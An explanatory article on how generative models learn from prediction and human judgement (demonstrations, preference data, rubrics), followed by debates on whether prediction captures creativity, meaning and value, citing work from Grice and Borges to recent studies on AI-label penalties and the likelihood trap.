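# Human judgement and preferences in the training of generative models

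## How generative models learn from data, and where people's judgement comes in

A generative model is a computer program that produces new text, images, music or video after training on a very large collection of examples. The chatbots ChatGPT and Claude run on generative models of text, called large language models, and image generators run on related models. Training begins with prediction, in which a text model learns to predict the next piece of existing text and an image model learns to recover a clean picture from a noisy one. Nobody grades the model's output at this stage. Developers then add people's judgements through example answers, choices between rival outputs and, increasingly, written standards. Researchers ask whether prediction alone captures what makes an output creative, meaningful or good, and how far the added judgements make up for what it misses.

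### Next-token prediction

A language model works on tokens, which are chunks of text, often whole words but sometimes parts of words or punctuation marks. An algorithm draws up the list of tokens beforehand by counting which strings of characters occur often, so a common word gets its own token and a rare one is split into several. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, puts the usual size of this list, called the vocabulary, at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on two large models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, gives a figure of about 128,000.

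Given any stretch of text, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. These probabilities sum to 1 and form a probability distribution over next tokens. In Barolo's example, a model that receives the words "The study found that" might give 8% to "participants", 6% to "women", 5% to "men" and 3% to "students", and spread the rest thinly over thousands of other tokens. The percentages depend on the model's parameters, which are the adjustable numbers inside the network. The larger DeepSeek-V4 model has 1.6 trillion of them. Training changes the parameters so that the percentages fit real text better.

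Cross-entropy loss measures how well the model fits the training text. At each position, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If that probability was 0.25, the loss is −ln 0.25 = 1.39 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). The loss would be 0.69 at a probability of 0.5, 4.61 at 0.01, and 0 at 1. An optimisation algorithm then adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Because the text itself supplies the correct next token, this needs no human labels, and developers can repeat the step on an enormous scale. DeepSeek, for example, used more than 32 trillion tokens.

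Log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to some data. It is the cross-entropy loss with the sign reversed, so lowering the loss on the training text is the same as raising its log-likelihood. The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, so its log-likelihood is the sum of their logarithms. For example, a four-token passage whose tokens receive 0.25, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.1 has a probability of about 0.011 and a log-likelihood of −4.49.

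Even a perfect predictor has some loss when the same text can continue in more than one way. If a phrase continues in four different ways in the data, each equally often, a model can do no better than give each continuation a probability of 0.25, and its average loss there will be 1.39 nats however long it trains. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the proportions in the data. The quality of the writing affects the loss only to the extent that better writing is more common in the data.

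### Image models

Most image generators learn by removing noise, a method called diffusion. Ventura's *A Process-centric Analysis of Modern Generative AI As Computational Creativity* describes it alongside the method for text. Developers take a training image, usually in a compressed form, and add random noise to it over a series of steps. The model receives a noisy version, the step number and a description of the picture, and has to predict the noise. The loss is the squared difference between the predicted noise and the noise the developers added. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and repeatedly subtracts the model's prediction, using the user's description to guide each step. All parts of the picture become clear together, whereas a text model writes one token at a time. In the standard theory, lowering a weighted sum of the squared errors raises a lower bound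 on the log-likelihood of the training images, so the image model learns to fit its data, as a text model does with cross-entropy. Music models use either method, and their tokens may stand for notes or for samples of the sound wave.

### Sampling and temperature

To write a text, the program starts with a prompt, which is the text the user supplies. It then picks a token according to the model's probability distribution, a step called sampling, adds the token to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. It repeats this until it picks a special token that marks the end. Every token it picks depends on the prompt.

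The program could always take the most probable token, but as Barolo notes this gives dull, repetitive text, and the same text every time. Sampling straight from the distribution has the opposite fault. Each strange token is improbable, yet there are so many of them that one turns up often enough to derail the passage. Most systems therefore reshape the distribution first, with a setting called temperature. At temperature τ a token with probability pᵢ gets the new probability

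pᵢ^(1/τ) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/τ)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Take a choice between two tokens with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. At τ = 1 nothing changes. At τ = 0.5 the probabilities become 0.94 and 0.06, and at τ = 2 they become 0.67 and 0.33. Barolo's rule of thumb is 0.3 to 0.7 for work that needs consistency and 1.0 to 1.5 for exploratory or creative writing. Temperature makes unlikely tokens more or less frequent, but it never alters their order: the token that the model ranked first stays first.

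### Base models, fine-tuning and KL divergence

A base model is a generative model that has learned only to predict data, before any training on people's judgements. It can be fluent and well informed but still awkward to use. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a handbook on the later stages of training, gives the example of a quiz question. A base model may well follow it with "What is the capital of Italy?", because on the web one quiz question is usually followed by another. That is a sound prediction, but it is useless to someone who wants an answer.

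The simplest remedy is supervised fine-tuning, which continues the prediction training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, typically instructions paired with good responses. The loss is still cross-entropy. Only the training data change, and this changes the continuation to which the model assigns the highest probability after a question.

Fine-tuning of any sort shifts a model's probabilities, and researchers need a way to express how far. They mostly use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. In words, it is the average, over outputs drawn from one distribution, of how much more log-probability that distribution gives them than a second distribution does. For distributions P and Q,

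KL(P ‖ Q) = Σₓ P(x) ln [ P(x) / Q(x) ]

The result is zero when the two distributions agree everywhere and positive otherwise. In the earlier example of a phrase with four equally common continuations, suppose a model gives one of them a probability of 0.7 and the other three 0.1 each. With the data as P and the model as Q, the divergence is 0.43 nats. The model's average cross-entropy loss exceeds the unavoidable 1.39 nats by this amount, because the loss always equals the entropy of the data (its unpredictability) plus the KL divergence from the data to the model. Prediction training can therefore reduce only the divergence. Swapping the two, with the model as P and the data as Q, gives 0.45 nats. Training on preferences uses the same formula as a penalty that grows as the new model's probabilities move away from those of the model it started from.

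### Where judgement can enter

There are five points at which people can put their judgement into a generative model or its outputs.

- Developers choose the training data, and so decide what the model learns to predict and in what proportions. According to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the company behind ChatGPT filtered its text for quality and safety, while DeepSeek removed batches of web pages that software had generated from templates.
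- People write demonstrations, examples of the response they would like to see, and the model learns from them through supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI worked with experienced professionals to create data of this kind for office and other knowledge work.
- Judges compare two or more outputs and pick the better one. Their choices, or preference data, can train the generative model directly or train a reward model, a second model that scores outputs in the judges' place.
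- Experts or developers write down criteria that a good output must meet, and a person or another model scores outputs against the list. The criteria may cover a single task, in which case the list is a rubric, or the general conduct of a model, as in the "constitution" that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models.
- Whoever uses the model can supply information about the situation along with the prompt, such as who will read the text, what it is for, or a few samples of the wanted style.

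Data and demonstrations change what the model predicts without changing the loss. Comparisons and criteria usually introduce a different objective, a score for the whole output, which the model can raise by writing text that appears in none of its training documents. Information in the prompt changes the probabilities for the current output but not the model's parameters, so its effect ends with the conversation unless the developer later trains on a record of it.

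Data selection is the oldest of these and is easy to overlook, because the loss itself includes no judgement of quality. But the loss penalises deviation from the training set, as Ventura points out, and human developers choose that set. Ventura therefore credits those developers, not the system, with supplying the concept of what the model makes.

### From prediction alone to mixed training

In 2017, researchers at Google published the transformer, the network design behind almost all current language models. The same year, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained programs to play Atari games and control simulated robots using people's choices between pairs of short clips. The two lines of work were not combined at first. OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-3 (2020) were trained only to predict text, and users got answers by writing prompts that the desired answer was likely to follow.

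OpenAI applied human comparisons to text in 2019 and to summaries in 2020. In 2022 its InstructGPT combined written demonstrations with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to earn higher scores from a reward model that has learned from people's judgements. ChatGPT followed the same approach in November 2022 and made it the norm. Direct preference optimisation, which needs less computation and no separate reward model, came in 2023. From 2024 developers put growing effort into reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks whether a mathematical answer matches the known one or code passes its tests. These checks don't depend on anyone's taste, though people still choose the tasks and write the tests. *What Broke & Why* gives the resulting order of training as prediction, supervised fine-tuning, preference training, and then reinforcement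 learning on checkable tasks.

Developer documents from 2026 broadly support that order, though the stages mix more than the sequence suggests. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text and more than a billion images, along with users' conversations where their settings allow it. The list also includes material generated by OpenAI's earlier models, so some of the judgement in the data comes from models that had already been through preference training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds that the model learned to reason through reinforcement learning, and that work on its conduct ran from choosing what went into the first training data to grading outputs at the end. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a similar mixture of web text, other datasets and synthetic data, followed by further training towards the values in the constitution.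 Anthropic still uses crowd workers for "preference selection", but in its account of their work it does not say how many comparisons they make or how much weight these carry.

DeepSeek has moved furthest from the 2022 pattern. It first trained specialist models by fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. For tasks that a program cannot check, it dropped the conventional reward model, which outputs only a number and needs a great deal of human labelling, and had the model itself judge outputs using rubrics. DeepSeek reports better results from only a small set of human annotations, though this is the developer's assessment of its own method. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly published training recipe, keeps the RLHF stage but uses no new human labels. An existing public reward model supplies all the scores. The prompts come from an older collection of human comparisons, but the recipe does not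 train on the human choices in it. At this stage, people's judgement therefore reaches the model only indirectly, through whatever data other developers used to build the reward model.

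## What can make an output creative, meaningful or good

People who judge a model's output may be judging whether it is creative, meaningful or good. An output can easily have some of these properties without the others. A bus timetable is meaningful and useful without being creative, and a random string of words is new but worthless. Writers also disagree about whether to judge each property from the output alone or to consider who or what made it, and how. Much of the argument about generative models comes from this disagreement.

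### Creativity

Psychologists mostly use a "standard definition" of creativity, which requires a creative thing to be both original and effective. Mark Runco and Garrett Jaeger set it out in 2012 and credited the psychologist Morris Stein with an early statement of it from 1953. What counts as effective depends on the field. A creative bridge has to stand up, for example, and a creative joke has to be funny. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and Creativity* (Franceschelli, 2025) cites estimates of more than a hundred rival definitions. *Analyzing Ambiguity in the Standard Definition of Creativity* still calls the standard one relatively consensual, but finds two ambiguities in it.

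The philosopher Margaret Boden says a creative idea must be new, surprising and valuable. An idea may be new only to the person who has it, or new in all of history. A child who works out unaided why two odd numbers always add up to an even number has an idea that is new in the first sense. Boden also distinguishes three ways of being creative, which Franceschelli illustrates as follows.

- Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as an analogy does in writing or a collage in visual art.
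- Exploratory creativity finds something untried within an existing style or practice, whose rules and habits Boden calls a conceptual space. Inventing a new way to cut fries is an example.
- Transformational creativity changes the space itself, so that people can have ideas that were previously inconceivable. Free verse did this to poetry and abstraction did it to painting.

The simplest measure of surprise is surprisal, which is higher when the observer thought the event less likely. For a language model, it equals the training loss at a single token. Every frame of television static has very high surprisal because nobody can predict the pixels, yet viewers soon lose interest. Bayesian surprise instead measures how far an observation changes the observer's beliefs, usually as the KL divergence between the beliefs after it and the beliefs before. Static scores close to zero on this measure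 because another frame barely changes what the viewer believes. But a false and shocking news report could score highly on both measures, so neither is a reliable measure of value. Training a model to predict existing text lowers the surprisal of that text, and experiments are needed to find out whether such a model can still be creative.

All of this concerns the product, and by that standard a machine is creative if the things it makes are creative. Other researchers look at the process. Franceschelli describes the human process as a cycle: a person becomes motivated, gathers what they need, produces a response, checks it, and repeats the cycle if the check fails. Interest in the activity for its own sake plays a large part. He does not regard the algorithms that train and run a generative model as a creative process in themselves, even if people were creative in inventing them. Ventura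 traces the same division through the study of creative software, where an early method scored samples of a program's output without considering how the program produced them. He mentions Mozart's dice game, an eighteenth-century pastime in which the player only throws dice to select ready-made bars of music, though the resulting minuet may be charming. Olatunji and Sheppard (2025), in *Next Token Prediction Is a Dead End for Creativity*, move further from the product and locate creativity in the live exchange between performers in a rap battle.

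### Meaning and intention

In 1957, the British philosopher Paul Grice gave the best-known account of meaning as intention. He set aside cases such as "those spots mean measles", where one thing is simply a sign of another. On his account, a speaker means something by an utterance when the speaker intends to produce some effect in an audience, such as a belief, intends the audience to recognise this intention, and intends that recognition to be part of the audience's reason for responding. Grice gives the example of Herod presenting Salome with the head of John the Baptist, which fails the last condition. Herod wants her to know that John is dead, but she can see that for herself whatever he intends, so he has shown her the fact without telling her. Grice then explained the meanings of words in terms of what speakers regularly intend by them.

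Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, applied a similar idea to language models. They define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent it can be used to evoke. Understanding means recovering i from e. They distinguish this from conventional meaning, which stays constant across all uses of an expression. A listener starts from the conventional meaning and adds what they know about the speaker and the situation. Bender and Koller argue that a system trained only on text gets expressions without the intents behind them, so it has no way to learn the relation.

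Bender and Koller's thought experiment has two English speakers, A and B, alone on separate islands and exchanging messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. Small talk goes well, since a reply only has to fit the conversation. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks how it went. The octopus doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, so it sends back a compliment like those B used to send, and A may accept this. Finally, a bear chases A, who has only some sticks and begs for advice, and the octopus fails to help. They conclude that the earlier replies seemed meaningful only because A assumed that anyone who writes English is trying to communicate, and so supplied the meaning.

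They gave GPT-2, a 2019 model, the bear question, and it generated "You're not going to get away with this!" Today's chatbots do far better, but that is not a clean test of the argument because developers now train many of them on images and people's judgements as well as text.

*Meaning without reference in large language models* (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022) argues that the meaning of a word lies mainly in its connections to other concepts, a view called conceptual role theory. It rejects the assumption that meaning comes from reference, the link between a word and a thing in the world, and treats reference as one optional part of a concept's role. "Justice", for example, has meaning but no object to point at. A postage stamp could be made of glass, too small to see, or entirely electronic, and people would still recognise it as a stamp, because they know that someone pays for it and attaches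 it to a letter to have it delivered. On this view, a model can learn many such connections from text. Piantadosi and Hill cite work by Abdou and colleagues in which a model trained on text recovered much of the geometry of colour, meaning which colours are close to each other. They do not claim that models have the whole of human meaning.

Their evidence is mostly about similarity. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) points out that conceptual role theory has traditionally also required sensitivity to inference and to the way concepts combine. For example, a model should treat "and" so that "A and B" licenses the conclusion "A". *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) holds that even "and" has no meaning when a language model produces it.

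Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, dispute that each speaker must establish reference through contact with the world. They draw on a tradition that includes the philosopher Saul Kripke, who held that a name refers to something because of the history of its use, passed from speaker to speaker. Someone who has only heard the name of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, and believes nothing true about him, can still ask a question about him. A model's training text comes from the same history of use, and Mandelkern and Linzen argue that this may be enough for the model's words to refer.

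Kripke thought that a person who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from, a condition that *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) quotes. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* uses this requirement against Mandelkern and Linzen. Piantadosi and Hill, however, argue that models have intentions of a kind. They think large models probably plan implicitly as they produce text, but their evidence is indirect.

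Both replies explain what words mean better than they explain what a speaker means. Either could explain how "coconut" in a chatbot's reply is about coconuts, but neither shows that anyone was trying to tell the reader something. Researchers were divided even on the narrower question of whether a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in a 2022 survey of the field by Michael and colleagues, about half of respondents agreed that it could.

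### Value in the work and value in its making

A work's value depends partly on qualities anyone can find by examining it, such as a tight plot, a vivid image or a correct proof, and partly on how and why someone made it. Han van Meegeren's forged Vermeers lost most of their standing when he confessed in 1945, although the paintings themselves had not changed.

In his *New Yorker* essay *Why A.I. Isn’t Going to Make Art*, the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang (2024) gives the following argument, which rests largely on how art is made.

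1. Art results from many choices. A writer chooses almost every word, so a story of 10,000 words takes something like 10,000 choices.
2. Someone who writes a prompt makes few choices. A prompt of 100 words contains about 100.
3. The program has to fill in the rest. It can average the choices of other writers, which gives bland prose, or imitate a single writer, which gives derivative prose.
4. The choices that the user leaves out matter. Decisions about single sentences count for as much as decisions about the plot, so a good idea in the prompt cannot make up for them.
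5. Companies sell these programs on the promise of a large output for little effort, and so have no reason to build tools that ask for thousands of choices.

Chiang concludes that the usual kind of prompting does not produce art, but he allows for exceptions. The film director Bennett Miller generated more than 100,000 pictures with DALL-E 2, an OpenAI image generator, repeatedly revising his prompts and the results, and exhibited 20 of the pictures. Chiang thinks a person who exercises such fine control could deserve to be called an artist.

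Wong (2024), in *Ted Chiang Is Wrong About AI Art*, disputes Chiang's opening premise that art requires a large number of choices. Dada artists dropped strips of paper and pasted them where they fell, Salvador Dalí fired ink-filled bullets at lithographic stones, and Vera Molnár let simple algorithms place her lines. Critics once mocked the Impressionists for pictures that seemed to take too little work. If these are art, the premise is false. Wong agrees with Chiang that the programs themselves lack thought and intention, and he defends them only as tools or materials for human artists. Oliver (2024), in *Why Ted Chiang was wrong*, disputes that the technology inherently rules out good art. He considers it an open puzzle why models that do well at other things write such poor poetry.

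Wong's examples show that simply counting choices is not enough. Picking one picture out of 5,000, roughly Miller's ratio, amounts to about 12 yes-or-no decisions, while freely picking one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 amounts to about 16. Miller's final selection of a picture would then count for less than one word of a story, which is hard to believe. Chiang could reply that the maker's choices need to matter but need not be numerous. But then a short, well-judged prompt might qualify, and his argument would become a claim about how most people use the tools. His third premise also describes the technology loosely. A text model samples one continuation from a distribution and does not average existing stories, though low temperatures do favour the most common wording. The blandness of the results needs to be measured, and it may change with the model and its training. In the Center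 for Digital Humanities' interview *The Incompatibilities Between Generative AI and Art* (2025), Chiang still finds it hard to imagine AI helping writers do good work, and compares its creative potential to that of art made with digital scanners, a niche genre.

Separately, he argues that language requires an intention to communicate, and that ChatGPT has none. "I'm sorry" is among the least original sentences in English, but a sincere apology has value because of the person who makes it. A child's fan letter to an athlete may read like countless others, but it matters because the child meant it. This value comes entirely from the act of making the apology or writing the letter, so better wording could not add to it.

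The literary scholar William Wimsatt and the philosopher Monroe Beardsley argued in 1946 that critics should not judge a poem by its author's intentions. They reasoned that readers can see what the poet was trying to do from the poem itself if it succeeds, and that if it fails, the evidence has to come from letters or diaries, which are facts about the poet. They compared a poem to a pudding, which works or doesn't regardless of what the cook intended. Their opponents often point to irony. Daniel Defoe's 1702 pamphlet calling for harsh treatment of religious dissenters was a parody, but some readers took it as sincere, and how good it is seems to depend on whether he meant it as a parody.

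If Wimsatt and Beardsley are right, a poem from a language model could be good even though nobody intended anything by it. Their argument does not cover Chiang's examples of an apology and a fan letter, because they made an exception for practical messages, which succeed only when the reader infers the intention correctly. Many of the texts people ask chatbots to draft are practical messages, and the relevant intention is then the sender's.

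### Identical words by different authors

Jorge Luis Borges's story "Pierre Menard, Author of the *Quixote*" (1939) describes a case in which two texts have the same words and differ only in how they were made. Menard, an invented French writer of the early twentieth century, sets out to write *Don Quixote* by arriving at the same words through his own experience rather than copying them. He manages two chapters and part of another. The narrator, a devoted friend, compares a sentence by Cervantes with the identical sentence by Menard, which calls history the mother of truth. He reads it as conventional praise of history when Cervantes writes it, but as a startling claim that history produces truth when it comes from Menard, a contemporary of the philosopher William James. He also finds the style different, since Cervantes wrote the ordinary Spanish of his day and Menard writes an affected,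 antique Spanish.

Menard's text is unoriginal as a product, because Cervantes published the same words in 1605, but writing it was a very original act. In Bender and Koller's terms, Menard and Cervantes use the same expression e with different intents i, so they mean different things by it, although its dictionary meaning is almost the same. Philosophers disagree about value because they disagree about whether there are two works to compare. Arthur Danto held that there are, since the time and the author help to make a work what it is. Nelson Goodman and Catherine Elgin held that Menard only produced another copy of the same work, which anyone may read in either way. Wimsatt and Beardsley would disregard Menard's private plans, but they accepted the public history of words as evidence, and so perhaps the date. Borges makes his narrator a comic figure and doesn't indicate whether the narrator's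 enthusiasm is justified.

### What an "AI-made" label changes

Experimenters can run a small version of Borges's story by showing people the same text under different names. *Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026) used two stories of about 200 words each, written by Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each participant read one story under a human author's name, the AI system's name or no name. The analysis covered 254 people, after 46 others were excluded for failing a check on the label or the plot. The average rating, on a seven-point scale combining creativity, enjoyment, originality and willingness to recommend, was 4.72 with the human label, 4.52 with the AI label and 4.37 with no label, differences that could easily be due to chance.

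The label had a large effect on how long participants thought the story had taken to write. They guessed that the human author had spent about 148 minutes on it and the AI system 6 minutes (these are geometric means, which limit the influence of extreme guesses). Within the AI-label group, people who guessed longer times enjoyed the story more (correlation 0.37). People with a favourable attitude to AI were also more willing to recommend a story labelled as AI-written.

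A much larger project did find lower ratings. For *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, Raj, Berg and Seamans ran 16 experiments with about 27,000 participants between March 2023 and June 2024. Telling readers that AI was involved lowered their evaluations by 6.2% on average, according to Michigan Ross in *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. Most of the experiments used text from ChatGPT, but one, described in the project's *Online Appendix*, used five prize-winning stories from 2018 to 2022, presumably written without AI. Readers still rated a story's appeal 0.393 points lower when they believed that an AI model had written it, and 0.390 points lower when they believed that a person had written it with an AI model.

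The two sets of results are compatible. Todasco and Cesare's gap between the human and AI labels is about 4% in the same direction, and they say their sample was too small to detect an effect of that size. The cause of the penalty is less certain. In every experiment where Raj and colleagues measured how authentic the story seemed, accounting for those ratings removed the penalty. But they assigned only the labels at random, so a reader who dislikes a story for some other reason may call it inauthentic as a result.

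### What a judge can detect from the output alone

A judge who sees only the output can detect most of its value, such as whether an argument holds, a joke is funny or the wording is exact. To judge effectiveness, the judge also needs to know the output's purpose, which the prompt may not make clear. The judge can detect surprise too, but only relative to their own expectations. Recognising whether something is historically new requires knowledge of earlier work, so an expert may recognise a borrowing that a casual reader admires as new, though even an expert can miss one.

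Anyone who knows the language can understand the conventional meaning of the words. A judge can only infer whether there was an author with intentions, what those intentions were, and how much effort, sincerity and creativity went into the process. The label experiments suggest that people make such inferences and that these can shift their ratings a little. When judges compare two outputs and know that a model produced both, beliefs about authorship give them little reason to prefer either one. A reward model normally has even less information, since its score depends only on the prompt and the output. Given the same prompt, it would have to score Menard's chapter and Cervantes's identical chapter equally.

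## Does predicting data capture that value?

Prediction training rewards a match with existing text, whether or not that text is original, moving or true. An argument against relying on prediction alone starts from this fact:

1. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the proportions in the training data.
2. The writing that is most common in the data is not the writing most worth having.
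3. So a perfect predictor, sampled at temperature 1 with no special prompt, produces ordinary work most of the time and excellent work only as often as it occurs in the data.

The first premise is a mathematical fact about cross-entropy, but no real model reaches the minimum. In *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015) fitted a single bell-shaped distribution to data from several separate clusters, which it was too simple to match. The fit with the highest likelihood gave no data point a very low probability, so it also covered the empty space between clusters. Two other measures of fit led to a narrower distribution that matched one cluster well and missed the rest. A limited model trained on likelihood may therefore produce some samples that resemble nothing in its data, which is worse than the ordinary work the argument predicts.

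The second premise is hard to dispute for web text as a whole, but the argument only limits how often prediction leads to valuable work. Suppose one story in a thousand is excellent. A perfect predictor would then write an excellent story about once in a thousand attempts. That story could well be new, because a model that had fully learned how people write would also give some probability to stories nobody has written yet. Generating a thousand stories may take little compute, but someone still has to recognise the excellent one.

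The conclusion also depends on the prompt. A prompt improves the output to the extent that similar text tends to come before good writing in the training data. After two pages of fine prose, for example, the most likely continuation is more fine prose. The words "a brilliant short story" are weak evidence that good writing will follow, since people write them above bad stories too.

### A low loss with bad samples

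Theis and colleagues also showed that a model can have an excellent loss and still produce almost nothing but rubbish. Take a good model p and a bad one q, such as a source of random noise. Combine them in a mixture that draws 1% of its outputs from p and the other 99% from q:

m(x) = 0.01 p(x) + 0.99 q(x)

Probabilities are never negative, so m(x) is at least 0.01 p(x) for every possible output x. Taking logarithms gives

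ln m(x) ≥ ln p(x) − ln 100 = ln p(x) − 4.61

The mixture's loss on any output is therefore at most 4.61 nats higher than the good model's, however long the output is. On a 1,000-token passage where the good model's loss is 2 nats per token, the total rises from 2,000 nats to at most 2,004.61, an increase of 0.23%. The two models' average losses would be almost the same, yet 99 out of every 100 passages from the mixture would be noise. The bound holds whatever q is, so if q produced fluent clichés instead, the mixture would produce clichés 99% of the time and its loss would still be at most 4.61 nats higher.

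A prompt can repair much of this. Once the mixture has received a prompt x, the share of its continuations that come from the good model is

α = σ(ln p(x) − ln q(x) − ln 99)

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Suppose the prompt has 20 tokens and the good model has a loss of 60 nats on it. If q picks tokens at random from a vocabulary of 50,000, its loss on the prompt is 216 nats. The expression in brackets is then about 152, so α is practically 1 and the noise disappears. Theis and colleagues used this point to defend log-likelihood as a measure for tasks in which the model receives real input, such as filling in the missing part of a picture. But the repair works less well when q is merely mediocre. If q has a loss on the prompt only 3 nats higher than the good model's, α is 0.17, and 83% of the continuations are still mediocre.

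The mixture shows that a model with a low loss can still produce poor samples, but ordinary training is unlikely to produce such an extreme case. Removing the noise lowers the loss slightly, so an optimiser with enough time would remove it. Theis and colleagues also cite work by Gerhard and colleagues, who found that image models with better likelihoods tended to produce samples that fooled more people. The samples were small image patches and every model was trained on likelihood, so the correlation may not hold more widely, but it suggests that among similar models a lower loss often goes with better samples.

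A model can also have good samples and a bad loss. A program could store a thousand admired short stories and recite one at random. Readers would rate its output highly, but it gives every other story a probability of zero, so its loss on a newly published story is infinite. Theis and colleagues describe an image version that stores training pictures and adds noise too faint to see. Its loss is finite but very poor. Mixing 1% of a good model with 99% of this memoriser produces convincing samples almost every time, and the loss is again at most 4.61 nats higher than the good model's. A judge who did not recognise the stored works would think the memoriser was creative, although it never produces anything new.

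### Why the most probable text is often poor

If a model's own probabilities tracked quality, a program could generate a thousand stories and keep the most probable one without a human reader. Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) tested how well probability tracks quality in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, using the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. They collected continuations of short openings across a wide range of log-likelihoods, and crowdworkers rated them on a five-point scale from "Terrible" to "High Quality". Ratings rose with log-likelihood up to about −58 nats and then fell, a pattern Zhang and colleagues call the likelihood trap.

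One of the openings is a complaint about a company's phone menu. A continuation with a log-likelihood of −229 was gibberish full of garbled names, one at −86 was reasonable, and one at −23 mostly repeated the opening.

Part of the reason may be that the most probable long sequence can be very different from a typical one, as with tosses of a biased coin. If heads has a probability of 0.6, the single most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, with a log-probability of −51 nats. A particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails has a log-probability of −67. Yet 100 heads almost never occurs, because only one sequence has 100 heads while an enormous number have about 60. Similarly, a text made up entirely of the most likely tokens is unlike anything people normally write. Zhang and colleagues did not investigate the cause of the trap, but they mention that others have suggested flaws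 in the models and oddities in the training data.

Plain sampling rarely falls into the trap, since fewer than 0.5% of the samples in this study had a log-likelihood above the turning point. The problem arises when a program searches for the most probable text or uses a very low temperature. Zhang and colleagues also built a sampler that favoured continuations that were probable as a whole and discarded everything above the turning point, but it still did poorly against ordinary methods that choose one token at a time. They found that those ordinary methods differed little when variety mattered most. When quality mattered more, nucleus sampling, which picks only from the most likely tokens that together hold a set share of the probability, did best. Probability was therefore useful for avoiding nonsense but not for finding the best text.

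Later work with GPT-2 found that reducing repetition within a text does not make separate texts more varied. *Unlikelihood* training lowers the probability of unwanted tokens, such as those that would repeat earlier text. *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021) compared a model trained this way with an ordinary one, always taking the most likely token from each. Within each text, the rate of repeated four-token sequences was 0.004 for the unlikelihood model and 0.584 for the ordinary one. But the unlikelihood model's separate texts overlapped more, scoring 0.78 on a measure of overlap, against 0.65 for the ordinary model. Current models are far stronger than GPT-2, so the exact turning point should not be expected to carry over to them.

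### Planning and originality in small tasks

Another objection, which doesn't depend on the perfect predictor discussed at the start of this section, is that next-token training makes originality harder to learn from limited data. *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains this with a pun: "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." The person who invents the joke has to think of the punchline before the question, even though the punchline comes last in the text.

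The sibling-discovery task lets a program score this. It uses a hidden network in which each "parent" is connected to several "children". Each training example lists two children of the same parent, followed by the parent. In the pun, "shoes" and "spies" are the children and "sneakers" is the parent. The model has to learn the connections from these examples alone, then produce valid triplets that were not among them. This is a simple version of what Boden calls combinational creativity.

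The researchers sample a set T of outputs from the model and calculate

creativity = (number of different outputs in T that are valid and absent from the training data) / (number of outputs in T)

Suppose a model produces 100 triplets, of which 20 are invalid and 40 are copies of training examples. If the remaining 40 include 10 duplicates, the score is 30/100, or 0.30. The memoriser described earlier would score zero, as would a model that produced only invalid triplets. A model that kept repeating a single new triplet would score close to zero.

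Nagarajan and colleagues expect next-token training to struggle here for the following reason.

1. During training, the model sees both children before it has to predict the parent. It can do this by finding the one parent they share, which requires no planning.
2. Once the model has learned this shortcut, the final token gives it no reason to learn to choose a parent first.
3. The model then has to learn the second child from the first, which means learning which children go together. With m parents of n children each, this takes on the order of m·n² examples. A model that chose the parent first would need only about m·n.

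With 100 parents of 50 children each, the difference is between roughly 5,000 examples and 250,000. A next-token model with enough data could still learn the right probabilities, so the claim is about efficiency.

To test it, the researchers fine-tuned Gemma, a Google language model with 2 billion parameters, in two ways. One was ordinary next-token training. The other combined it with "teacherless" training, in which the model predicts all the tokens of an example without seeing any of the earlier ones. The combined method raised the creativity score almost fivefold on sibling discovery and on a related task, finding triangles in a network. It also did better on two tasks that involve constructing new patterns. In almost all settings, the model lost points mainly because it copied its training examples.

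The choice of model also mattered. A small text diffusion model, which fills in all the tokens over several steps, scored up to five times as high as a GPT-2 model of similar size trained to predict the next token. Teacherless training gave that small GPT-2 model little or no benefit.

Nagarajan and colleagues also tried a new source of randomness. They put a random string, called a seed, before each training example, then gave the trained model new seeds. Different seeds led to different and often original outputs, even when the model always chose the most likely next token. In several settings this worked better than raising the temperature. The researchers suggest that a seed may help the model settle on one idea at the start, but say they do not understand why arbitrary strings have this effect.

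In the conference talk *The Creative Limits of Next-token Prediction*, co-author Raghunathan extends the argument to mathematical reasoning, where repeated sampling often produces the same mistakes. Raghunathan reports that a prefix that steers the model towards different lines of reasoning makes the search four times as efficient.

It is unclear how much this implies for stories or scientific ideas. Every valid triplet is as good as any other, so the tasks measure originality and variety but not value. Nagarajan and colleagues acknowledge that real novelty is far harder than finding new examples of a known pattern. In a first test on news summaries, multi-token training made the outputs of larger GPT-2 models only slightly more varied at the same quality, and not on every dataset.

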